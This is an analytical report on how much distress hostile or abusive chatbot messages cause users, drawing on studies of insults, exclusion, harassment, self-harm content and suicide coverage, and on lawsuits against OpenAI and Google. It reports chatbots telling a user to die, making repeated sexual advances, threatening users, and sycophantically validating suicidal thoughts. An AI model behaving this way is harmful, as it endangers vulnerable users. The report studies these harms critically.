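
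Telling a user that a message was a glitch may therefore not make them feel better immediately, even if they believe it. Developers should still tell them, because someone who thinks a stalker wrote the message would also worry about their safety.

Unlike Cyberball, the experiment in *Do People Get Used to Insulting Language?* (Struiksma, De Mulder and van Berkum, 2022) used insults. It recorded participants' brain activity and skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal. The participants were all women, and the insults and compliments came from fictitious men. Insulting words such as "idiot" drew attention however often they appeared. A later brain response, usually taken as a sign of emotional processing, was also larger for insults than for compliments at first, but the difference faded with repetition. Insults didn't raise skin conductance more than compliments did.

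Both brain responses appeared whoever the insult was about. This is weak evidence against the idea that directed abuse always hurts more than abuse about someone else. But nobody in the experiment was really speaking to the participants, so even the insults that mentioned them were hardly personal. ScienceAlert's *Spoken insults stir up more brain activity than compliments* quotes the researchers calling their set-up "a far cry from real life".

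*Apology Isn't Good Enough* used a more believable insult. In Japan, 48 students each spent ten minutes writing an essay on a social problem, then received a harsh evaluation from an unseen, fictitious fellow student. An apology reduced the students' urge to confront the other person but not their anger. Chatbots often apologise after a bad reply, and companies do so after bad publicity. If the result carries over to these apologies, they might stop a user from retaliating while leaving them just as angry.

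These experiments mostly test healthy volunteers. *Impact of social exclusion on salivary progesterone and estradiol* compared women with and without borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves intense fear of rejection. The women with the disorder felt more threatened than the other women both when they were left out of Cyberball and when they got the ball more than their fair share, and the gap was only slightly wider after exclusion. Some people would feel bad after a hostile chatbot message partly because they already felt bad before it.

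### What makes abuse worse

The best-supported link is between repeated harassment and greater harm. *Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth* describes a Danish study in which adolescents were asked about bullying at two points in time and assessed for depression at age 28. The risk of depression was higher for those who reported bullying at one point than for those who reported it at neither, and higher still for those who reported it at both. Even those who reported it at only one point had presumably been bullied for a while, so the study can't show how much bullying it takes to have an effect. A confounder that lasts through adolescence, such as poverty, could also produce this pattern.

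Stalking combines repetition with fear of a particular person. Statistics Netherlands' *225 thousand victims of stalking in the Netherlands in 2023* found that 74% of victims of online or offline stalking had emotional or psychological problems as a result. Among women, 55% felt less safe, 29% reported anxiety and 28% had disturbed sleep. The Australian Institute of Criminology notes that stalking and controlling behaviour are often part of an ongoing pattern that victims find hard to stop. In its survey, a third of online stalking and harassment incidents involved a current or former partner or a family member.

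The effect of a threat is difficult to measure separately from everything that comes with it. The more severe incidents in the Pew survey upset people about twice as often as the milder ones, but Vogels grouped threats with stalking, sexual harassment and sustained harassment. A threat seems likely to frighten people mainly if they think someone could carry it out. A chatbot normally can't, though some users don't know that. One Replika reviewer reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after the chatbot said it would chase them.

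The evidence on sexual messages is also weak. Iroegbu, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 136 women for *Investigating the Psychological Impact of Cyber-Sexual Harassment* (2024), and 44% had experienced sexual harassment online. Those women had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and trauma and were less satisfied with their bodies. They were also more likely to have been sexually harassed in person, which could explain some of the symptoms. The study was small and cross-sectional. In longitudinal data, the odds ratio for unwanted sexual comments among females fell to 1.18 after adjustment.

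Online harassment may do more damage when the victim knows the harasser. *Hate and harassment in academia* reports that 30% of surveyed Finnish university staff had experienced online harassment in the previous six months. Victims harassed by members of their own university community had more PTSD symptoms than other victims. A colleague knows personal details, has broken the victim's trust, and may see the victim again in person. A chatbot that a user has relied on for months could have the first two features but not the third. The survey can't show which of these features matters.

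An audience probably also makes an insult worse. *No laughing matter* (2017), another study of brain responses, tested this with a simulated crowd. According to a British Psychological Society article, some insults and compliments were followed by the on-screen phrase "and they feel the same way" and two seconds of laughter. The laughing crowd made the emotional response to insults stronger and longer. Because the phrase and the laughter came together, the experiment can't show whether people minded being watched or being laughed at. A private chat with an AI system has no audience unless the user posts a screenshot of it.

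Bullying may also be worse when the victim can't escape it. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Nearly 240 thousand bullying victims in 2021*, 58% of all bullying victims had emotional or psychological consequences, compared with 76% of those bullied both online and in person. Victims in the second group couldn't end the bullying by logging off or leaving the building. But they may also have received more abuse in total, so the higher figure isn't clear evidence that being unable to escape makes bullying worse.

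### How a chatbot's outburst compares

A single hostile message from a general assistant lacks most of the features associated with serious harm in these studies. Repeated sexual advances or insults from a companion chatbot have more of them.

| Feature | Sustained harassment by a person | One outburst from a general assistant | Repeated abuse from a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Often for weeks or months | None | For as long as the user keeps chatting |
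| Audience | Often | Usually none | Usually none |
| Someone who could act on a threat | Possibly | No, though the user may fear so | No, though the user may fear so |
| Personal details | Common if the harasser knows the victim | Whatever the user has typed or the system has stored | Often a long history of confidences |
| Trust in the source | Ranges from none to that of a partner | Some, as a useful tool | Often strong, as a supposed friend or partner |
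| Surprise | Fades as the victim learns to expect more | High | High at first, then lower |
| Escape | Difficult, as the harasser can follow | Easy, by closing the window | Technically easy, but harder for an attached user |

The table describes typical cases, but there are exceptions. A person can send one nasty message and never write again, and that message has more in common with a chatbot's outburst than with stalking. A general assistant can also abuse someone more than once, as Yuanbao did with Jianghan. Users don't know at first whether an outburst is a one-off, so a student who has to use the same program for tomorrow's assignment may spend the evening wondering whether it will happen again.

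### Which findings carry over

The most relevant findings for one message from a general assistant come from the Pew survey's data on people's latest incident and from laboratory studies of single rejections. They suggest that many people would feel a jolt and that a minority would be very upset, perhaps one in six after a plain insult and more after something that felt like a threat. For most of them, the feeling would probably fade within hours or a few days, although neither kind of study tracked people's mood from day to day after one message. Reddy's account of being scared "for more than a day" fits this estimate well.

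At the hypothetical rate of about 1,100 abusive replies a year from one popular chatbot, 17% would still mean nearly 190 very upset people. Both figures are uncertain, so the true number could be much higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that abuse hurts as much when people know a machine produced it.

The odds ratios for depression and the findings on PTSD symptoms in health workers shouldn't be applied to a single message. The odds ratios compare people who had experienced bullying with people who hadn't, and part of the difference existed before the bullying began. The health workers' symptoms followed severe or prolonged harassment.

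When a companion chatbot is abusive repeatedly rather than once, as with the Replika reviewers whose chatbots kept making sexual advances after they objected, research on repeated harassment is a reasonable guide to the kinds of harm to look for, including anxiety, disturbed sleep and depression. It is a poorer guide to how common those harms are, because a user who can delete the app, is abused in private and faces no physical pursuer should on average be better off than someone whose ex-partner is stalking them. The difference may be smaller for a lonely person who has confided in the chatbot every night for a year, because deleting the app would also mean losing what feels like a close friend.

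## Does abuse hurt less when it comes from a machine?

The estimate that about one person in six would find a plain insult very upsetting comes from a survey in which nearly all the harassers were presumably human. Whether it applies to insults from chatbots depends on why insults hurt.

People have spent their lives reacting to what other people say, so out of habit they may find hostile words about as hurtful even when they know a machine wrote them. But much of the pain of abuse may come from believing that someone meant it, in which case a machine's insult should hurt less, at least for readers who think machines can't mean anything. Both explanations could be partly true.

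### Treating computers like people

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues began research known as "computers are social actors". Briefly's *Why It Feels Wrong to Be Rude to AI* describes one of its findings, that people evaluated a computer more politely when they filled in the evaluation on that same computer. Nass and Youngme Moon later attributed such behaviour to "mindlessness", meaning that social cues trigger social habits before people consider whether the habits make sense.

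People's politeness to computers is weak evidence that computers can hurt their feelings, because they may be polite for other reasons. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude to a rude robot, mainly because the rudeness might affect bystanders or the rude person's own character.

Experiments on exclusion are more relevant because they measure bad feelings. *How low can you go?* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004) tried to make Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game, too trivial for being left out to hurt. Some players believed that a computer controlled the other characters, but exclusion still affected them about as badly as exclusion by people. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, the excluded players got the ball only once or twice, at the start. They felt angrier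 than the included players and reported less self-esteem, belonging and control, even when they were told that the other characters were following a prewritten script. *Excluded by Robots* (2021) mentions similar findings with virtual humanlike characters.

Exclusion generally has a very large effect in studies using Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game, so exclusion by a computer probably does too. That effect would be hard to explain by perceived malice, because a script can't dislike anyone.

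But Cyberball may be a poor test of whether the source matters. Players who never get the ball will say they didn't belong no matter who withholds it, although this doesn't explain the anger. The game also seems insensitive to other differences between sources. *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* found that exclusion hurts no less when it comes from a group the player despises. If the game can't detect that difference, it could easily miss one between people and computers.

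In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) had 40 people each play 35 rounds of a strategy game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper made encouraging remarks to half of them and hostile remarks to the rest, such as "I have to say you are a terrible player." The remarks did not depend on how well anyone was playing.

The discouraged players were in a worse mood afterwards (an effect size of roughly 0.7, converted from the published test statistic). The researchers also concluded that discouragement made people play less rationally, but the evidence for this is weak. Among the players who went on to a second session, the discouraged ones had played the first session more rationally than the encouraged ones. Discouraged players also beat the robot about as often as encouraged players (16 of 20 versus 15 of 20).

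Two players' comments fit the two explanations. One said of the discouraging robot, "It kept making me doubt myself." Another disliked some of the remarks but said the robot was programmed that way, "so I can't blame it". The experiment had no human opponent, so it can't show whether the same words from a person would have hurt more. It also had no silent robot for comparison, so some of the difference in mood may have come from the praise.

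### Pain that somebody meant

*The Sting of Intentional Pain* (Gray and Wegner, 2008) describes the best-known experiment on intention, which used electric shocks. It analysed data from 43 people, each paired with a partner in the next room who secretly worked for the researchers. The partner chose whether the participant would judge musical tones or rate a shock. In one group the partner chose the shock, and in the other the partner chose the tones, but participants knew that the system was swapping the tasks without the partner's knowledge.

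The researchers had set the shocks to a level each person found very uncomfortable, and the two groups rated them about equally in practice rounds. Once the partner was involved, intended shocks averaged 3.62 on a seven-point discomfort scale and unintended ones 3.00, a difference with an effect size of about 0.7. Unintended shocks also hurt less as the session went on, while intended ones kept hurting just as much.

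The difference may overstate how much malice adds. In the unintended group, the partner had picked the harmless task, so participants could feel that someone had tried to spare them. Users of a malfunctioning chatbot have no such comfort. But intention may matter more for words than for shocks, because a shock is unpleasant either way. *The Power of Good Intentions*, a later paper by Gray, points out that the speaker's intention can turn an apparently cruel remark into a harmless inside joke.

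In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had participants read about a company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human specialist had given female applicants lower ratings. In the main test of outrage, with 770 people, ratings averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human, an effect size of 0.42. The effect size was 0.26 in a broadly representative British sample of 1,503 and 0.34 among 155 Norwegian technology workers. Participants attributed less prejudice to the algorithm, which statistically accounted for the lower outrage.

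So people are somewhat less outraged at machines, but most of the outrage remains. These participants were also only reading about a wrong done to strangers. An observer's outrage depends heavily on who deserves blame, but a person who is insulted may feel fear or shame without blaming anyone.

It also isn't settled that people see less malice in machines. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the opposite for the same discriminatory act, in four studies with 1,252 participants. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories is unlikely to explain the conflict.

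Beliefs about the sender also affect how people take friendly messages. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues ran two randomised studies with 492 people (*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 2026). In emotional conversations, AI-written replies created more closeness than human-written ones, but only when the researchers labelled the AI replies as human. If kind words create less closeness when people know a machine wrote them, cruel words may also hurt less.

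### The same rudeness with two labels

*Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compared the two explanations most directly. In the experiment, 104 people chatted for about four minutes with the same language model, which was either polite or rude. They believed they were chatting with either a chatbot or another participant. The rude version was dismissive and argumentative, but its instructions ruled out slurs and threats. Afterwards, people rated 12 emotions from 1 to 5.

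| Average rating | "Human", polite | "Human", rude | "Chatbot", polite | "Chatbot", rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six negative emotions combined | 1.79 | 3.20 | 1.75 | 2.65 |
| Angry | 1.58 | 3.65 | 1.49 | 2.64 |
| Distressed | 2.37 | 3.10 | 2.03 | 2.64 |
| Proud | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.80 | 2.16 |

Rudeness raised negative emotions by 0.9 points when people thought they were talking to a chatbot and by 1.4 points when they thought they were talking to a person. The effect sizes, calculated from the published averages, are about 1.0 and 1.9. Rudeness alone can therefore upset people even when they know it comes from a chatbot, though the increase in this sample was about two-thirds as large as when they thought it came from a person.

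Ludlage concludes that tone matters far more than who people think they are talking to. Tone clearly matters, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the partner's perceived identity. Labeling the partner as a human or a machine made no statistically significant difference to how rudeness affected negative emotions overall (p = 0.12). However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, and the observed difference was about 0.6. Also, 10 of the 44 people with a supposedly human partner said they doubted it was human, which probably made the difference look smaller.

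The label did significantly change the effect of rudeness on anger. That fits the intention explanation, since anger involves blame. Rudeness raised ratings of "distressed" by similar amounts under both labels, as the habit explanation would predict. But with 12 emotions tested, one or two such patterns could easily arise by chance. In written comments, some people found the rude chatbot funny or "sassy", while those who thought they were dealing with a person often felt attacked.

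The two rude groups differed by about 0.65 standard deviations. Suppose this difference carried over to real abuse, upset followed a bell curve, and a human's insult would make 17% of people very upset. Then a machine's insult would make about 5% very upset. At the hypothetical rate of 1,100 abusive replies a year, that is about 60 very upset people instead of nearly 190. But the experiment was small, and the margin of error around the 5% estimate runs from about 1% to 16%, so knowing that the sender is a machine could prevent most of these reactions or hardly any.

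### What could change a user's reaction

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 66% of participants stressed that chatbots lack humanlike qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy. If abuse hurts because of the intention behind it, these people should be fairly well protected, and people who think the chatbot has a mind should be hurt more.

The evidence for that second prediction is mixed. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues described a discriminating algorithm to 737 people either as a tool or as something humanlike that forms its own opinions. The humanlike description made people see more prejudice in the algorithm (an effect size of 0.43), but outrage was 52 out of 100 in both groups. Something about the humanlike description must have reduced outrage enough to offset the effect of the extra prejudice, but the experiment doesn't identify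 what.

An insult might also change what the reader believes about the machine. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) cites earlier work in which robots that broke social norms seemed more capable of acting and feeling for themselves. In the paper's own studies, the robot swore at its own mistakes, which is very different from insulting someone. Still, someone who normally thinks of a chatbot as a tool may briefly wonder whether it is more than that when it says it hates them.

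Some readers suspect that a person wrote the abusive message, as some people did when Yuanbao insulted a user. Ludlage's anger ratings are the best available evidence of how much anger this suspicion adds, and they suggest about one point on a five-point scale. Tencent's denial that an employee had typed the reply could therefore have made the user less angry. Cyberball players were still hurt when they knew about the script, which suggests that such a denial wouldn't remove all the hurt.

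A user can also accept that a machine wrote the words and still blame the people who built it. When Bigman and colleagues told participants that a company hostile to women had programmed the algorithm, outrage was about as high as for a human offender (5.83 and 5.85 out of 7). Outrage was lower, at 4.96, when the company treated women fairly. Users have little reason to suspect the developer of malice when a homework assistant produces an apparently random outburst, but they have good reason to when a companion chatbot sends a blurred sexual photo and then a payment offer.

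Attachment probably makes a machine's insult hurt more, but the experiments described here tested people with machines that were new to them. Ludlage's participants had known their chatbot for four minutes at most. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may care what it "thinks" of them, even if they would say in a survey that it doesn't think. Its insults would then feel like rejection by a friend. The two-thirds figure from Ludlage's experiment could be much too low for such a person.

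Believing that machines are impartial could also make an insult worse. A victim can dismiss a person's remark as spite or jealousy, but can't do that with a program that has no motives. Bigman and colleagues asked 230 people how objective the biased recruiter was, and they rated the algorithm 51 out of 100 and the human 25 (an effect size of 1.04). The same belief might therefore reduce anger while increasing shame. Ludlage's pride ratings fit this idea, though the pattern could be due to chance. Rudeness lowered pride when it came from a "chatbot" and raised it when it came from a "human". Ludlage suggests that people may feel proud of standing up to a rude person.

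There is also some evidence against this idea. In six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving support from an AI than from a human. They may care less about an AI's opinion. But the AI in those studies was supportive, and people might take an AI's opinion more seriously when it criticises work they asked it to check. A programmer would find it hard to dismiss the word "dumb" from a tool that has been right about their code all week. The tool's supposed objectivity should matter less when it writes "Please die", because that isn't a judgement of anything it is good at.

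### The claim about Replika

Namvarpour and colleagues claim that harassment takes no less of a toll when the perpetrator isn't human, because Replika users described disgust, anger and fear, as victims of human harassers do. But the study didn't compare the two groups directly, and people can feel the same kinds of emotion at very different strengths. In Ludlage's experiment, rudeness caused anger whether it was labelled as coming from a human or a machine, but it caused more when labelled as human.

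The reviews also don't isolate the effect of a non-human perpetrator. Some reviewers thought employees were typing the messages, so they believed a human was harassing them. Others knew the messages came from software but accused the company of using sex to sell subscriptions, so they still had human intentions to be angry about. Namvarpour and colleagues list intent as a difference between harassment by an AI and by a person.

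The worst reviews support a weaker version of the claim, that knowing the harasser is a machine doesn't reliably prevent serious distress. The average distress could still be a third lower than with a human harasser, or it could be higher for people who had trusted the chatbot as a friend.

### An experiment that could decide it

Comparing a "human" with a "chatbot" isn't enough, because the two differ in more than intention. A better experiment would also vary intention within each. Participants would work on a real task with help from a chat window, and after several normal replies they would get a mildly insulting one. Everyone would see the same words, but the researchers would randomly assign one of four explanations:

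1. A person wrote the insult and meant it.
2. A person sent it by mistake.
3. A chatbot produced it through a malfunction.
4. A chatbot produced it because its developer had deliberately made it rude.

Four more groups would get the same information about who was replying, but their message would be neutral, to show how much of the reaction came from the insult.

If habit explains the hurt, all four insults should hurt about equally. If intention explains it, the deliberate insults should hurt more than the accidental ones, whether a person or a chatbot sent them. If a chatbot's malfunction hurts less than a person's mistake, something about machines other than their lack of intention must also matter.

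The researchers would need to measure anger, fear and shame separately, since the answer may differ between them, and check whether participants believed what they had heard. They would need about 350 people per group, or 2,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations in the effect of an insult. They should also ask about the message again the next day and a week later. However, researchers who deceive people normally explain the truth straight afterwards, which could change how participants feel. Participants could agree in advance to wait a week for a full explanation, provided the insult was mild and the researchers had excluded people at high risk. Repeating the experiment with people who have used a companion chatbot for months would show whether attachment changes the result.

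## Is text that urges death or self-harm more dangerous, and for whom?

Experiments on insults leave out death wishes and people at high risk of suicide because of ethics rules, so they can't show what Gemini's "Please die" would do to someone already thinking about suicide. The nearest evidence comes from research on news coverage of suicide and on self-harm content on social media. Families have also filed lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, but those conversations had little in common with a sudden outburst.

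### An order, a description and a staged suicide

Text about death can do harm in different ways, which a theory by the psychologists Klonsky and May helps to separate. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory in three steps. People start to want to die when they are in pain and have lost hope. The desire grows when the pain outweighs their sense of connection to others. They attempt suicide only if they also have the capability, which depends on temperament, experience and practical means.

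An instruction to die, such as Gemini's, contains no method, so on this theory it adds little to the reader's capability for suicide. But it could add to their pain, and calling them a burden could weaken their sense of connection. The same words should have much less effect on a reader who is neither in pain nor hopeless.

A description of self-harm is usually about someone else. It could give the reader an idea of how to do it, make self-harm seem normal or bring back an old urge. An AI system might produce one unprompted, for example by including a graphic scene of a pupil cutting herself when the user asked only for a school story.

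A chatbot can also talk about harming itself, as Replika did when it claimed to have poisoned or shot itself. This feels like a loss to an attached user, and it presents suicide as something people do when they are upset, as a description of suicide would.

This is only an application of the theory, and real messages can mix the types. A message that told the user to die and also named a method would presumably be more dangerous than a message that did only one of these.

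### Coming across self-harm content by accident

People often see self-harm content online without looking for it, which makes the research on it more relevant to unprompted outputs. The best-known study is by Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), who surveyed 729 US adults aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again a month later. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, 43% had seen a self-harm post on Instagram, and 80% of those said they had seen it by accident. Of the people exposed, 59% said it had disturbed them, and almost a third, or about 100 people, said they had then harmed themselves in the same or a very similar way because of what they saw.

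People who had seen such posts by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm at the second, and reported more suicidal thinking. The researchers adjusted for earlier self-harm, so the result doesn't simply reflect people who already self-harm seeing more of this content.

This still doesn't prove that seeing the posts caused the self-harm. Someone whose life was getting worse that spring might, for that reason, have both seen more of these posts in May and harmed themselves in June. Accidental exposure isn't random either, since people who follow others who self-harm will come across more of it. The researchers also told participants that suicide was one subject of the survey, which may have attracted people personally interested in it, and over 80% of participants were women. The figure of almost a third is therefore a poor estimate for young adults in general.

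*Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a much larger survey, in which about 95% of the more than 5,000 respondents had a history of self-harm. Of all respondents, 83% had seen self-harm content they hadn't searched for. When asked how seeing or sharing such content affected them, 35% said it worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved their mood, and 53% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. Yet 77% of those with a history of self-harm said they had harmed themselves more severely as a result of seeing it.

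These answers may not conflict, because the last one probably covers years of exposure. Someone who had seen hundreds of posts could answer yes because of one very bad night, so the risk from a single post must be far lower than 77%. The answer "it depends" is more useful because it suggests that the same message could have no effect on a person one week and hurt them badly in another.

Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Research Review*, looked at 15 studies of self-harm images and videos online. All 15 found harmful effects, nine also found protective ones, and none established causation. In one study of comments on a gallery of self-injury photos, 52% called the photos unhelpful and 45% called them helpful. Some viewers said the pictures put them off or relieved an urge. Another study looked for contagion in German Instagram posts and found no clusters of self-harm photos over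 time, although posted photos are an incomplete record of self-harm.

Most of the effects in the review don't apply to "Please die". Viewers compared their injuries with those in the pictures, joined communities that encouraged self-harm, or found support from people who had been through the same thing. A chatbot's instruction shows no injury and comes with no community, so it can't harm or protect people in these ways. The effects that could apply are the emotional jolt and the urge to self-harm that a reminder can set off.

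Susi and colleagues also excluded studies that examined only text, and they cite evidence that images provoke stronger emotions than words do. Their findings would therefore overstate the harm from written descriptions. But an abusive AI message is addressed to the user, unlike a stranger's photo, which could make it more harmful. None of the 15 studies measured how long the effects lasted.

### Suicide in the news

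Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled studies of media reports and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. Ordinary reports about suicide had no measurable effect on average.

A 13% rise is a small change in any one person's risk. At 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly the US rate, about 12 people per million die by suicide in a typical month. Coverage of a celebrity's death would add one or two per million, which is still about 500 deaths in a country of 330 million.

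Coverage can also protect people. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), by some of the same researchers, found that suicide rates in Austria tended to fall after newspapers wrote about people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope. They called this the Papageno effect. A later study linked a hip-hop song about a caller who gets help from a crisis line to about 245 fewer US suicides than expected over 34 days. These studies compare whole populations, so they don't show whether the people whose behaviour changed had read the articles or heard the song.

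The 13% rise and the protective effect can't be applied to a private message. Millions of people hear repeatedly about a celebrity's suicide, and some of them identify with the person who died. A chatbot's outburst has one reader and gives that reader nobody to imitate. But it also tells the reader to die, which a news report doesn't do, so it could be either less or more dangerous than the coverage.

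The finding about methods transfers most easily to AI outputs, at least to those that describe self-harm, because readers can imitate the details of a method whoever supplies them. The protective findings are more useful for deciding what a developer should write to a user afterwards. In an apology, a short account of someone who felt the same way and got through it would be more promising than the phrase "non-sensical response".

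### Who is most at risk

People already in crisis are the clearest concern. According to Klonsky and May's theory, they have the pain and hopelessness that an instruction to die could make worse. Over half of respondents to the large self-harm survey said their state at the time determined the effect. *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* also cites research in which people used such content differently depending on how distressed they were.

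A history of self-harm matters too, since it is a major risk factor for suicide in young people. But asking only whether someone has self-harmed would miss differences in how people respond to self-harm images. In one study that Susi and colleagues reviewed, people who were currently harming themselves often were more negative about the images' effects, as were those with little experience of self-harm. People who had a long history of self-harm, or who had stopped, were twice as likely to say the images had influenced them for the better.

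There is less direct evidence about past trauma, partly because researchers such as Kim and colleagues excluded people with signs of it. A user whose abusive parent used to call them worthless might find the same word from a chatbot much worse than another user would. A user with psychosis who already believed that hidden forces were singling them out could take the words "You and only you" in Gemini's message as confirmation.

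Many minors see this material. In the large self-harm survey, 69% had first seen self-harm content on social media at ages 11 to 14, and another 17% at 10 or younger. The Australian survey in *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* also included people who had not self-harmed. About half of its roughly 3,500 respondents had seen such content, and 21% of those were under 14 the first time. That share may be lower partly because some respondents grew up before social media.

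The Australian survey also shows why exposure and risk are hard to separate. Among young people, those with personal experience of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide had 2.65 times the odds of having seen such content and about seven times the odds of having searched for it. Researchers would not face this particular problem with a chatbot that abuses users at random, because nobody would have gone looking for the abuse.

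These surveys show that children encounter self-harm content, but they don't show that it harms children more than it harms adults. The main reasons for extra caution with children are that they have less experience of machines producing nonsense, may be too embarrassed to tell a parent, and can't easily get help by themselves.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users may be in crisis. People often merge separate categories or confuse users with messages when they quote these estimates.

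| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | Not given |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent (explicit or implicit signs) | Not given | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October 2025 shares still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so adding the two numbers would count some people twice.

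The true numbers could be quite different. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases, and when the signs are this rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. The system also misses people who are planning suicide but use ChatGPT only for unrelated tasks, such as spreadsheets. More people would also be in crisis at some point over a year than in any one week.

OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose conversations that models tended to fail, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The tests cover how the model answers someone who shows signs of crisis, and they would almost certainly miss an unprompted abusive reply that occurs once in millions.

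### How many abusive replies might reach people in crisis?

As a rough calculation, if a very popular chatbot sent 2.5 billion replies a day and one in 10 million was an unprompted abusive output, it would send 250 abusive replies a day, or 91,250 a year. Neither the reply volume nor the abuse rate comes from a measurement. If 0.15% of the abusive replies went to people showing signs of suicidal planning, those people would receive about 137 a year.

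The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Abusive replies a year | Replies reaching the group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 91,250 | 137 |
| One reply in 1 million is abusive | 912,500 | 1,369 |
| One reply in 100 million is abusive | 9,125 | 14 |
| People at risk get ten times as many replies as other users | 91,250 | About 1,350 |
| Share of messages with suicidal signs (0.05%) replaces share of users | 91,250 | 46 |
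| Group is people with signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of users) | 91,250 | 64 |

The starting case uses the share of users at risk as the share of replies that go to them. This is correct only if they each get as many replies as everyone else. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night gets far more. If people at risk each got ten times as many replies as other users, that 0.15% of users would receive almost 1.5% of all replies.

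The estimate of 46 covers only abusive replies to messages that themselves contain signs of suicidal thoughts. It leaves out a person who mentions suicide on Monday and gets an abusive reply to a question about a recipe on Tuesday, when they may still be in crisis.

Every row also assumes that abuse is equally likely whatever the user writes. The Copilot tests with the emoji prompt suggest it may be more likely in conversations about distress, but it may be less likely because OpenAI trains its models specially for these conversations and has routed some of them to safer models. If the rate in these conversations were five times higher or lower, 137 would become 685 or 27.

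"Abusive" also covers replies as mild as Yuanbao's "Get lost." If only one abusive reply in ten urged death or self-harm, about 14 such messages a year would reach people who show signs of suicidal planning.

These numbers don't measure injuries. Some people would close the chat, and others might be frightened for a day. A few might harm themselves, but people planning suicide are already at high risk, so some would have done so without the message. Suppose eight of the 137 would have harmed themselves in the following month without the message, and ten actually did. The extra two might be due to the message or to chance. Even a developer with complete records would struggle to tell which from one year of data.

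### What families allege about long conversations

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide mostly concern conversations that lasted weeks or months. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April, sued OpenAI in California. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that over months the GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too eager to agree with and please users.

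The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen in July, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. By 1 December, a coordinated California proceeding included 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One plaintiff, a Canadian mother, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

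Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and their examples include a chatbot promoting suicide, assisting with it or failing to discourage it. Of these, only promoting suicide could be an unprompted abusive output.

Google faces a similar case. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans, and died by suicide that October. *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) describes Gavalas's father's claims that his son fell in love with the chatbot and came to believe he had to free it from "digital captivity", and that it led him towards violence and then suicide.

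### Why months of encouragement differ from an outburst

Gemini's message to Reddy was hostile, but the lawsuits usually allege harm from a chatbot's warmth. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely person every night can gain their trust, so that its later suggestions seem to come from a friend. A sudden "Please die" after 20 homework answers is so unlike the earlier replies that the reader has an immediate reason to think something has gone wrong. Gavalas's lawyers write that "This was not a malfunction" and blame a design that kept the chatbot in character and treated his distress as material for a story.

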